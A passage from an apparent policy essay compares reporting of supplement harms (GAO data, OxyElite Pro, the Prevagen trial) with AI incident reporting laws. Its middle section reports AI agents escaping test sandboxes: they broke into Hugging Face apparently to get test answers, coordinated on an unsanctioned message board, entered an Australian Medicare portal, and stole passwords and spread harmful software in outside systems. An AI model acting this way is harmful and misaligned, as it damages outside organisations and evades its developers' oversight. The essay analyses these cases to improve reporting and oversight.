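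GAO made a fairer comparison by counting only the poison centre calls in which someone had a bad reaction after using a supplement as directed. There were 4,863 of these from 2008 through 2010, out of 145,775 calls about supplements. The FDA received 3,827 reports in the same three years. GAO could not tell how many cases were in both sets, so the FDA may have missed far more than the roughly 1,000 cases that separate the two totals.

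In *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements*, Geller and colleagues (2015) used records from 63 hospitals chosen to represent emergency departments across the country, rather than relying on people to report harm. Staff read the clinical notes from 2004 through 2013 and picked out visits that the treating doctor had attributed to a supplement. They found 3,667 cases, from which the study estimated 23,005 visits a year nationally, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18,600 to 27,400. About 2,150 of those yearly visits led to hospital admission.

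Weight-loss and energy products accounted for 72% of the visits involving palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart, and more than half of those patients were between 20 and 34. Among people aged 65 and over, 38% of the visits were for choking or trouble swallowing a pill, usually a vitamin or mineral. Both problems can be dangerous, but a regulator would deal with them very differently.

The 6,307 reports in GAO's four-year count average about 1,577 a year, or 7% of 23,005. The table includes this comparison with the others.

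| What is compared | FDA reports | Outside count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poison-centre reports about supplements, 1999 | 460 | about 13,000 | 4% |
| Emergency visits, yearly average | 1,577 | 23,005 | 7% |
| Hospital admissions, yearly average | 459 | about 2,150 | 21% |
| Poison-centre cases after use as directed, 2008–2010 | 3,827 | 4,863 | 79% |

None of these ratios is a true reporting rate, because nobody matched the FDA's reports to the patients in the other counts. Some people in the FDA's files never went to an emergency department. The 7% figure also compares counts from different years, and about a fifth of the emergency visits involved young children who took supplements while unsupervised. Excluding these children raises the ratio to about 9%. Most of the other patients went home the same day, so in many cases the company would have had no duty to report even if it had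 known.

Hospital stays allow the closest comparison, since the 2006 Act counts them as serious. GAO found 1,836 reports that mentioned one, or 459 a year. That is 21% of the estimate by Geller and colleagues, or about 15% to 34% given the survey's margin of error. The two sources still differ, because a doctor had blamed the supplement in every case in the survey, while anyone could have made the link in the FDA's reports. The survey probably missed cases too, because some doctors may not have asked about supplements, and *Sports nutrition supplements and adverse events*, a review of published case reports, notes that 23,000 may be an underestimate.

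These numbers support only a rough estimate, but the FDA probably receives reports of a minority of serious cases, though considerably more than 1% of them.

### OxyElite Pro

In the summer of 2013, doctors in Honolulu saw previously healthy people with severe hepatitis or sudden liver failure and no obvious cause. On September 9, the Hawaii Department of Health learned of seven such patients, the first of whom had sought care in May. All seven had taken OxyElite Pro, a supplement for losing weight and building muscle made by the Texas company USPlabs.

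Seven cases were enough to cause concern because the illness is so rare. The United States has around 2,000 cases of acute liver failure a year, or about three every four months in a state the size of Hawaii, and most have a known cause, such as a paracetamol overdose. If OxyElite Pro had caused seven heart attacks instead, nobody would have noticed them among the thousand or so that Hawaii would expect over the same months.

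State investigators then looked for more cases with help from the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By early October they had found 29 people in Hawaii with unexplained hepatitis who had taken a supplement for weight loss or muscle building, the CDC reported in its weekly bulletin. Of these, 24 had used OxyElite Pro. Eleven of the 29 were hospitalized, two received liver transplants and one died. *The Role of Adverse Event Reporting in the FDA Response to a Multistate Outbreak of Liver Disease* (Klontz et al., 2015) counted 55 reports from across the country of otherwise unexplained liver disease in people who had used the product. Thirty-three of those patients were hospitalized and three received transplants.

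The FDA and the state warned the public on October 8, a month after the first alert, and the FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter three days later. Earlier that year, the company had replaced the DMAA in OxyElite Pro, a stimulant the FDA was trying to remove from the market, with aegeline, a compound originally found in the bael tree. It had not given the FDA the advance notice that the law requires for this kind of new ingredient. That omission made the product adulterated, so the agency could act without first proving that aegeline damages the liver. On November 6, the FDA invoked its power under a 2011 food safety law to order a recall if the company refused to carry one out, and USPlabs recalled the product within days. Federal prosecutors later alleged that the company had promised in October to stop selling OxyElite Pro and then hurried to sell its remaining stock.

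The case against the product is strong but incomplete. Klontz and colleagues reported that laboratory tests found no hidden drugs, toxic metals or other known poisons in it. Teschke and colleagues re-examined the Hawaiian cases and argued that many had other possible causes. The investigators had also searched specifically for people who took this type of supplement, so they were bound to find some users of any popular brand. Still, 24 of 29 is a very high share for one brand, and chance could explain it only if the brand were extraordinarily popular in Hawaii.

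Two months from alert to recall is fast compared with ephedra, or with Hydroxycut, which the FDA took seven years to link clearly to liver disease. According to GAO, the agency received only a little over 20 reports about Hydroxycut in that time. The Hawaiian cases were easier to connect because the patients fell ill close together, in a place where a few specialists would see most of them. Seven patients in seven different states might have been recorded as separate, unexplained cases. The 2006 Act deserves little credit for the first alarm, which came from doctors and a state health department.

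### What reports can and cannot establish

Reports of harm are good for raising a signal, meaning a reason to suspect a problem and investigate. In 1997 the FDA followed up reports about supplements containing plantain and found that some contained *Digitalis lanata*, a plant that acts powerfully on the heart. It warned consumers and asked the makers to recall their products. In 2008 people in three states reported muscle cramps, hair loss and joint pain after taking Total Body Formula, and CDC scientists used poison-centre records to trace how far the outbreak had spread. The reporting system works well for cases like these because the symptoms are unusual and clustered, and a laboratory can test the remaining product.

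Weaker signals require statistics, and one common method compares proportions. If liver injury appears in 2% of all supplement reports, it would be expected in one of the 50 reports about a particular product. If it appears in 20 of them, the product deserves a closer look, even if nobody knows how many people take it. The method needs enough reports, though, and FDA officials told GAO that the small number of supplement reports was their greatest difficulty in identifying safety concerns. Most of the products named in mandatory reports appeared in only about one report. By comparison, the FDA received more than 1.8 million reports about prescription drugs from 2008 through 2010.

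As with ephedra, we cannot calculate a rate of harm from reports without knowing how many people use the product. Six of the ten supplements with the most mandatory reports in GAO's analysis were multivitamins. Their ranking reflects how many people take them and is little evidence of whether they are dangerous. A supplement maker may know only how many bottles it has shipped, whereas an AI incident law could require a chatbot company to report how many users it has. FDA warns researchers in its *README File for the Data Extract from the Human Foods Complaint System* (2026) not to estimate risk from the reports at all.

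A report also usually can't prove that the supplement caused the harm, as the ephedra cases had shown. FDA reviewers judged the link to the supplement "certain" in 212 of the 6,307 reports, or 3%. For 4,211, or 67%, they had too little information to say. Even these judgements were not very reliable. Reviewers had originally called the link certain in 14% of the reports, but moved most of those cases to other categories when the agency rechecked their work for consistency.

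The 2006 Act did little to improve the quality of the reports companies send. The FDA asks for at least an identifiable patient, the person who made the complaint, the responsible firm, the suspected supplement and a serious event. A company can meet that minimum without finding out the patient's age, medical history or other medicines and, as in Metabolife's day, has little reason to ask. Age was missing from about a third of all reports, and pregnancy status was missing from 98% of those about women and girls.

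### What the FDA did with them

The HHS Office of Inspector General could document only 32 safety actions based on the reporting system between January 1994 and June 2000, about five a year. One might have expected mandatory reports to increase that number greatly.

GAO compared the firms and products named in mandatory reports with those in roughly 4,700 FDA actions from 2008 through 2011, including inspections, warning letters, import refusals and recalls. Only 61 of the actions, about 1%, came after the FDA had received a mandatory report about the same firm or product. Forty-seven of these were inspections. The rest were eight import refusals, three recalls, two warning letters and a consumer alert, and most of the recalls and refusals concerned Hydroxycut. GAO found no matches for seizures, injunctions or criminal investigations.

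The 1% figure could overstate or understate the role of the reports. GAO could not confirm that a report had prompted any of the 61 actions, so some of the matches may be coincidences. But its comparison excluded voluntary reports and cases in which a report influenced a decision without leading to formal action. Many of the 4,700 actions also had nothing to do with injuries. Inspectors can refuse a shipment with a faulty label, for instance, even if no one has been hurt. The low percentage is therefore less damning than it sounds, but the absence of any seizure or injunction suggests that the reports rarely contributed to the FDA's toughest measures.

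FDA officials said that most reports contain too little information to establish cause, and that the agency usually needs a cluster of reports along with published research. This is reasonable given the burden of proof under DSHEA. Money was also a constraint. In 2012 the poison centres' association offered the FDA four years of supplement data for $800,000, after a large discount, but the agency's yearly budget for processing and monitoring supplement reports was nearly $400,000. Companies had to send their mandatory reports on paper by post, and FDA staff typed them in.

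Several of these problems have since eased. According to GAO, the FDA began accepting mandatory reports online in January 2014, signed a contract for the full poison-centre database in September 2016 and put its own raw data on the web that December. The inspector general had recommended fifteen years earlier that the FDA get the poison-centre reports.

GAO also recommended that the FDA record when a report contributes to an inspection, a warning or a recall. The FDA promised a tracking system for January 2019 but postponed it because of computer problems and a government shutdown, and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

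## Reports of harm from AI: the incidents of 2026

A supplement company usually learns of an injury only when somebody complains, and the FDA probably receives reports of only a minority of serious cases. AI developers, by contrast, can look for harm that nobody has complained about, because they run many of their products on computers they control and can keep logs of what those products do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic searched their logs and found break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

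The incidents involved agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The companies were training or testing these agents internally, without some of the safeguards used in the public versions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the tests ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. They were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but on July 8 they reached the open internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident.

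Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day, and published a first statement on July 21. Fifteen state attorneys general complained in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that OpenAI had identified its role only after Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI.

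OpenAI had evidence of trouble two weeks before the break-in but did not understand how serious it was. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a hacking test. They advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, they found that agents had taken over an internal system. They shut that system down, and the tests resumed on July 7. The people in charge of incident response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating with one another.

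### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed anyone's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

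The delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger than the damage it did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed the responsible Australian agency at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 23.

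The email came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A full account does have some value, since Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes. But the weakness in the portal was still there when the agency checked in mid-September, and a short email in August would have let the agency start fixing it a month earlier.

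### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30.

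Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the access open. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real company data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

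Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If it had waited for complaints, Anthropic might still not know about the incidents.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | by August 12 | September 10 | September 23, by the Australian government |
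| Anthropic's three cases | from April | July 23–24 | July 27 | July 30, by Anthropic |

### What the laws require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, better known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

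- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass. This means, roughly, that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
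- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised and combined. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

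New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, will apply from January 1, 2027, so it covered none of these incidents. The legislature's original version of June 2025 defined incidents more broadly than California's law. It included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and amendments in March 2026 brought its definition into line with California's. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must publish annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in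 the original version.

The European Union's *AI Act* has a lower threshold for harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include any that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

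The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets the reporting deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. Developers do not have to publish these reports. The duty to report began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking it until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

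None of these laws requires the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agents broke into. Australia could have not been told even if OpenAI had met every deadline in California and Europe.

### Which incidents would count

Nobody died or was physically injured in the three incidents, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause of California's definition could apply.

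The Hugging Face break-in comes closest. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls during a test meant to measure their hacking skills, not to see whether they would escape. But OpenAI could argue that breaking through a barrier is not deception, and that stealing test answers does not show a higher risk of mass death. California could reply that computer systems, like people, can be deceived, and that the law is about agents able to carry out a long cyberattack without human direction. Both readings are reasonable, so a company with a motive to stay silent would have an argument for doing so.

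The Medicare breach probably falls outside the clause, because the agent got past Australia's controls and the clause covers only the developer's. Anthropic's incidents are even less likely to qualify, because Claude did not need to defeat any barrier to reach the internet and usually assumed its targets were part of the exercise.

European law fits the break-ins better because the code of practice lists cybersecurity breaches separately. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as serious, as would Anthropic's worst case, which involved stolen passwords and real company data. The Medicare breach is less certain to qualify because the information was not sensitive. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test becomes "real-world" when an agent escapes from it by accident. OpenAI's research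 model was never going on the market, while GPT-5.6 had already reached some partners in June, so the exemption might cover one model in the attack but not the other.

If a chatbot encouraged a sixteen-year-old to harm herself for weeks and she was then admitted to hospital, California's definition would almost certainly not cover her case. Her injury would be far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that gives terrible answers in an ordinary conversation has not obviously escaped its developer's control. New York's definition would not cover her case either. Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users were injured.

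If the same girl had gone to hospital after taking a diet pill and her parents had complained to the company named on the label, federal law would have required the company to report the case within 15 business days, whether or not the pill was to blame. In Europe, the developer would have to report the chatbot case if it knew or reasonably suspected a causal link between its model and the harm. It would have 15 days from learning that its model was involved, or 10 days if the girl died.

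| Incident | California, and New York from 2027 | EU law with the code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably, within 5 days, unless the research exemption applies |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Arguable |
| Anthropic's three cases | Probably not | Probably for the worst case, unless the research exemption applies |
| Teenager in hospital after self-harm | Almost certainly not | Yes, within 15 days, if the developer suspects a link |

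The American laws are therefore poorly suited to what went wrong in 2026. Their drafters had disasters in mind. This narrow focus has some advantages, because officials get few reports and can take each one seriously. But regulators usually learn how to prevent disasters by studying smaller failures. The FDA, for example, investigated OxyElite Pro after fewer than 50 deaths in Hawaii.

### Voluntary reports and public databases

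Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies and victims, not from reports required by law. On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Shortly before, it had said it was "past time" for the company to define such standards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

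OpenAI deserves credit for describing failures that no American law clearly required it to disclose, whereas Metabolife withheld its complaints until the press reported a criminal investigation. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company can tell what share of the total they represent. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Axios report that the two companies and independent researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models slipped past restrictions or tried to avoid monitoring. Many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Even so, 19 cases cannot show whether agents are getting safer, because a company could publish more simply by becoming more candid.

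OpenAI's public disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report under SB 53, Anthropic might not have searched in July, and the organisations its models had entered might still not know.

Public databases make incidents from different companies easier to compare. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects cases mainly from news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort and summarise news reports. The monitor's entry on Anthropic's incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

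These databases are useful for finding examples, but they mostly hold what has already become public. They can include a teenager's injury if her family talks to a reporter. They could not have listed Anthropic's April incident before the end of July, because neither Anthropic nor, as far as anyone knows, the victim had noticed it. A rise in entries may also mean only that journalists have become more interested in AI.

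### Requiring developers to search

Developers could supply much better numbers. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. Nobody could calculate such a rate for ephedra. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

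Searching ordinary conversations is also feasible. OpenAI researchers have used AI models to review chats in which the user's mood got worse. Those chats were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Users seemed not to notice some of the problems, so a reporting system that relied on complaints would miss them.

But the deadlines in all three laws currently start only once the developer knows about an incident, and the two American laws do not require it to search its logs for one. Anthropic's April incident could have stayed in its logs for years without the company missing a deadline. DSHEA gives supplement makers a similarly weak incentive to look for harm, since they may have less to explain if they do not study their products. This is harder to excuse in AI because the developer already has the evidence and only has to look for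 it.

A better law would make developers search at fixed intervals for a short list of events, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. They would have to report what they found and how many runs they searched. They would also have to keep the logs long enough for someone else to repeat the search.

An auditor could then estimate how many incidents the developer had missed. Suppose the developer finds 40 incidents, the auditor searches the same logs separately and finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The developer has found 24 of the auditor's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 are 80% of the total, which is about 50. The true total would be higher if both searches tended to miss the same kind of incident, which is likely if they use similar tools. GAO could not make this rough estimate for supplements because it could not match the FDA's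 reports to the poison centres' cases.

A developer has no logs for a model that people download and run on their own machines. When another company builds an app on the developer's model, that company may hold information the developer needs to understand a conversation. Chat logs also do not record what happens after the user closes the app. A developer might see in a log that a girl was talking about self-harm, but would need to hear from her family, a doctor or a coroner to learn that she was injured. Searching logs can therefore supplement complaints about harm to people, but not replace them.

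Someone also has to interpret the logs. OpenAI's staff looked into an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. A law could partly address this problem by starting the reporting deadline when a company has enough information to suspect an incident, even if it has not yet reached a conclusion.

### Privacy, secrecy and too many reports

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would reasonably object to a law that made companies search those conversations for the government. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but explicitly does not require them to look for it. If the government compelled the search, a court could treat the company as a government agent and apply the constitutional limits on police searches.

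This objection is strong against a general search of customers' chats but weak against a search of the companies' own tests, where all the break-ins described here took place. Test data can still include private material. According to Brinsa, OpenAI disclosed in September that agents in its training and testing systems had posted on outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. But a company can remove such material before it sends a report, and the affected users would probably want the company to find the leak. For customers' conversations, a narrower duty seems wiser. When a family or doctor reports a death or a hospital stay, the company could be required to preserve the relevant chats, review them and report what it finds without the user's name.

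Public reports can reasonably leave out some details for security, because a precise account of how an agent got into a system could help a criminal do the same. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. This risk justifies a confidential report first and a public one after the victim has fixed the problem, but the victim should still be informed. Secrecy can protect the developer's reputation as much as anyone's security, so a law should set a deadline for the public report.

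Companies and regulators worry about the volume of reports. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns developers that its automated checks can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. In 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. No state office could read a report on each of them, and most reports would describe someone in distress whom the chatbot had not harmed.

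The number of reports depends on which events must be reported. A law could require a prompt individual report only when an agent enters an outside system or a person suffers serious harm, and accept yearly totals for failed attempts and near misses. The FDA's experience with supplements also offers some reassurance, because its officials complained that they received too few reports and that each had too little detail. AI developers could attach the relevant log, which would be far more useful than a single word like "stroke".

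OpenAI said that reviewing its agents' activity was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to a headline from Bot Mutiny. At that rate, two days of review cost as much as California's maximum penalty for failing to report, so the penalty alone gives a company little reason to look for incidents. A month would cost about $15 million, or 3% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where California starts to treat a developer as large. A smaller company would have fewer logs to search, and regular checks should cost less than an emergency review of billions of old runs. Still, the law should probably let companies examine a random sample of low-risk activity and save full searches for agents that could reach the internet.

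Even a well-designed deadline needs enforcement. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, must report serious data breaches to the country's privacy regulator. It reported 165 over seven years and took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

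## Prevagen: what counts as proof of a health claim

Injury reports are little help against a product that does not work but harms few people. The main legal tool against such a product is the FTC's rule that advertisers must have substantiation for their factual claims.

Prevagen, a memory supplement, is a good test of the rule because its maker had run a proper clinical trial. Prevagen did no better overall than a placebo in that trial, but the company still advertised it as clinically shown to improve memory.

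### A reasonable basis

The modern rule dates from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy. Pfizer had advertised that it anaesthetised nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint against the company, but it also held that a seller acts unfairly if it makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis. How much evidence that takes depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim and the type of product
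- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits to consumers if it is true
- the cost and feasibility of getting the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The commission restated much the same considerations in 2022, according to McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*. For supplements, these considerations often conflict. A false promise to prevent heart attacks could lead someone to skip a proven medicine, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But a large trial can cost millions of dollars, and if the claim is true, buyers lose out when the seller cannot afford to prove it.

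The FTC only has to prove that the seller lacked adequate evidence for a claim, not that the claim is false. In the ephedra case, by contrast, the FDA bore the burden of proof. The FTC's rule makes it easy to challenge a company that has done no research, if the company has made a specific claim.

Sellers must support health and safety claims with "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC orders usually define this as research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept as reliable. The definition does not specify how many studies are needed, so disputes tend to be argued between opposing expert witnesses. A seller who describes a pill's benefits as "clinically shown" is also making a claim about the evidence, and must have that clinical evidence even if the pill works.

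### When a seller needs a trial

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to a product or a comparison such as a placebo, and compare the groups. In December 2022 the FTC replaced its 1998 advertising guide for supplements with guidance on all health-related claims, as Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023) describes. The FTC had called randomised trials the most reliable evidence in the old guide, and in the new one it wrote that "as a general matter" companies would need them to support claims of health benefits.

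*Misguided*, a critique by the law firm Kelley Drye, treats the guidance as a rule that only a clinical trial will suffice. That slightly overstates it, since "as a general matter" leaves room for exceptions and guidance does not bind a court. Still, a company planning an advertisement would be unwise to count on being an exception.

The leading court decision is the D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (January 2015). Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FTC Ruling on Deceptive Advertising; Rejects First Amendment Challenge* (2015) reports that POM had advertised its pomegranate products as effective against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had paid for a great deal of research, but in one of its larger trials, with 289 people at risk of heart disease, the juice made no significant overall difference to the thickness of their artery walls.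 The FTC found many of the advertisements misleading and ordered POM not to make any disease claim without two randomised trials.

The court upheld the finding of deception but reduced the requirement from two trials to one. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, but an order about future advertising can also block true claims, so the government has to justify the order's scope. The judges worried that a blanket two-trial rule could leave consumers "denied useful, truthful information" about products that prevent serious disease (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). They objected to applying the rule across the board, so the FTC can still argue for two trials in a particular case.

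A single trial is fairly weak evidence that a product works. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Half of those chance results would favour the placebo, so about one useless product in 40 would pass a single trial by luck, and about one in 1,600 would pass two. A company could also run several trials and advertise only the one that favoured its product.

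The order against POM applied only to that company. In the Prevagen case, the judge left the question of whether the claims needed a clinical trial to expert testimony. Mary Sano, an Alzheimer's researcher at Mount Sinai, told the jury that memory claims required one.

### The Madison Memory Study

Quincy Bioscience, a Wisconsin company, began selling Prevagen in 2007. Its main ingredient is apoaequorin, a synthetic version of a jellyfish protein that binds calcium. Quincy theorized that the protein would travel from the stomach to the brain and regulate calcium in ageing brain cells.

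Between 2009 and 2011 Quincy tested Prevagen on 218 people aged 40 to 91 who had reported memory concerns. Some took Prevagen and the others a placebo. Both groups did nine computerised tasks at the start and again after 8, 30, 60 and 90 days. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for People of the State of New York* (2025) quotes Quincy's summary that "no statistically significant results were observed over the entire study population".

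Quincy then divided the participants into smaller groups, mostly by their scores on the AD8, a questionnaire that rates memory problems from 0 to 8. A recent graduate without a statistics degree compared Prevagen with placebo in dozens of subgroups. Among people who scored 0 or 1, those on Prevagen did significantly better in three of the nine tasks. Among people who scored 0 to 2, those on Prevagen also did significantly better in three tasks, but only one, a test of visual learning, was the same in both groups.

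The advertisements did not mention any of this. In a half-hour infomercial called "The Better Memory Show", Quincy's president, Mark Underwood, said that a large placebo-controlled trial had shown "great efficacy for Prevagen". The programme introduced him as a neuroscientist, although his only degree was a bachelor's in psychology. A graph on the packaging showed improvement on one task among people who took Prevagen. It left out the placebo group and the day-60 results, which did not fit the trend. Quincy's marketing development director testified that "savvy" consumers would look the study up online.

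SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Quincy Bioscience Said It Met Gold Standard to Support Advertising* reports Quincy's argument that it had run the kind of trial the FTC itself considers the gold standard, and that the low-scoring subgroups mattered most because Prevagen is for healthy people without dementia. This is a serious argument, since some treatments work only in mild cases. But the trial's protocol, the plan researchers write in advance, never mentioned the AD8, and Quincy had not excluded anyone for a high score. The argument also fits the advertising badly, because Quincy was promising to reduce memory problems and its good results came from the people who reported the fewest. Participants who scored three or more did not improve significantly on any task.

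### How luck produces a positive result

If Prevagen does nothing, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 30 independent tests, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one is about 79%.

| Independent tests of a useless product | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 60 | 95% |

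The regulators counted more than 30 extra analyses. Three of them gave significant results, according to *Prevagen*, an article by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest.

The 79% figure is only a rough guide because it counts flukes in either direction, and only half of them would favour Prevagen. The chance of at least one fluke in Prevagen's favour is about 53%, and the chance of three or more is only about 4%. On its face, the 4% figure supports Quincy.

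But the tests were far from independent. Everyone who scored 0 or 1 was also in the 0-to-2 group, so if a few of them did well by chance, both groups' results would improve. Chance positives therefore tend to cluster, which makes three positive results weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent. The number of tests may also have been well above 30, because the trial testimony described dozens of subgroups and nine tasks.

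A researcher who runs many tests should demand a stronger result from each. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than about 0.17% of the time, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5%. Janet Wittes, a statistician who testified for New York, compared Quincy's method to choosing which horse to bet on after the race. She said none of the company's subgroup results stayed significant after a commonly used correction.

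Sano pointed out that two groups sharing so many participants should have improved on the same tasks, but they mostly had not. If Prevagen helped memory, participants should also have done better on the other memory tasks. Jeremy Berg, a biochemist, testified that the stomach quickly breaks apoaequorin down into amino acids, so it could not work in the way Quincy described. A claimed effect with no plausible mechanism needs stronger evidence than positive results in a few subgroups.

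A trial of 218 people could miss a small benefit, so none of this proves that Prevagen is useless. Quincy could have run a new trial with only low-scoring people and named in advance the tasks it expected to improve. The substantiation rule required evidence of that quality before the advertisements ran. In December 2024, CSPI (2024) still described the Madison study as the product's only trial.

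### Nearly eight years in court

In October 2012 the FDA sent Quincy a warning letter for marketing Prevagen as a drug. Some of the marketing at the time mentioned Alzheimer's disease. The FTC and New York filed their lawsuit on January 9, 2017, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that had complained to the FTC in 2015.

Judge Louis Stanton dismissed it that September. He reasoned that the regulators had shown only that the subgroup method might produce wrong results, not that Quincy's results were wrong, as CSPI explains. This reasoning came close to requiring the government to prove the claims false, which would have left the substantiation rule with little force. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived the case in February 2019. Two years later the Supreme Court held, in a case about a payday lender, that the FTC could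 not use this kind of lawsuit to recover money, so only New York could still seek it.

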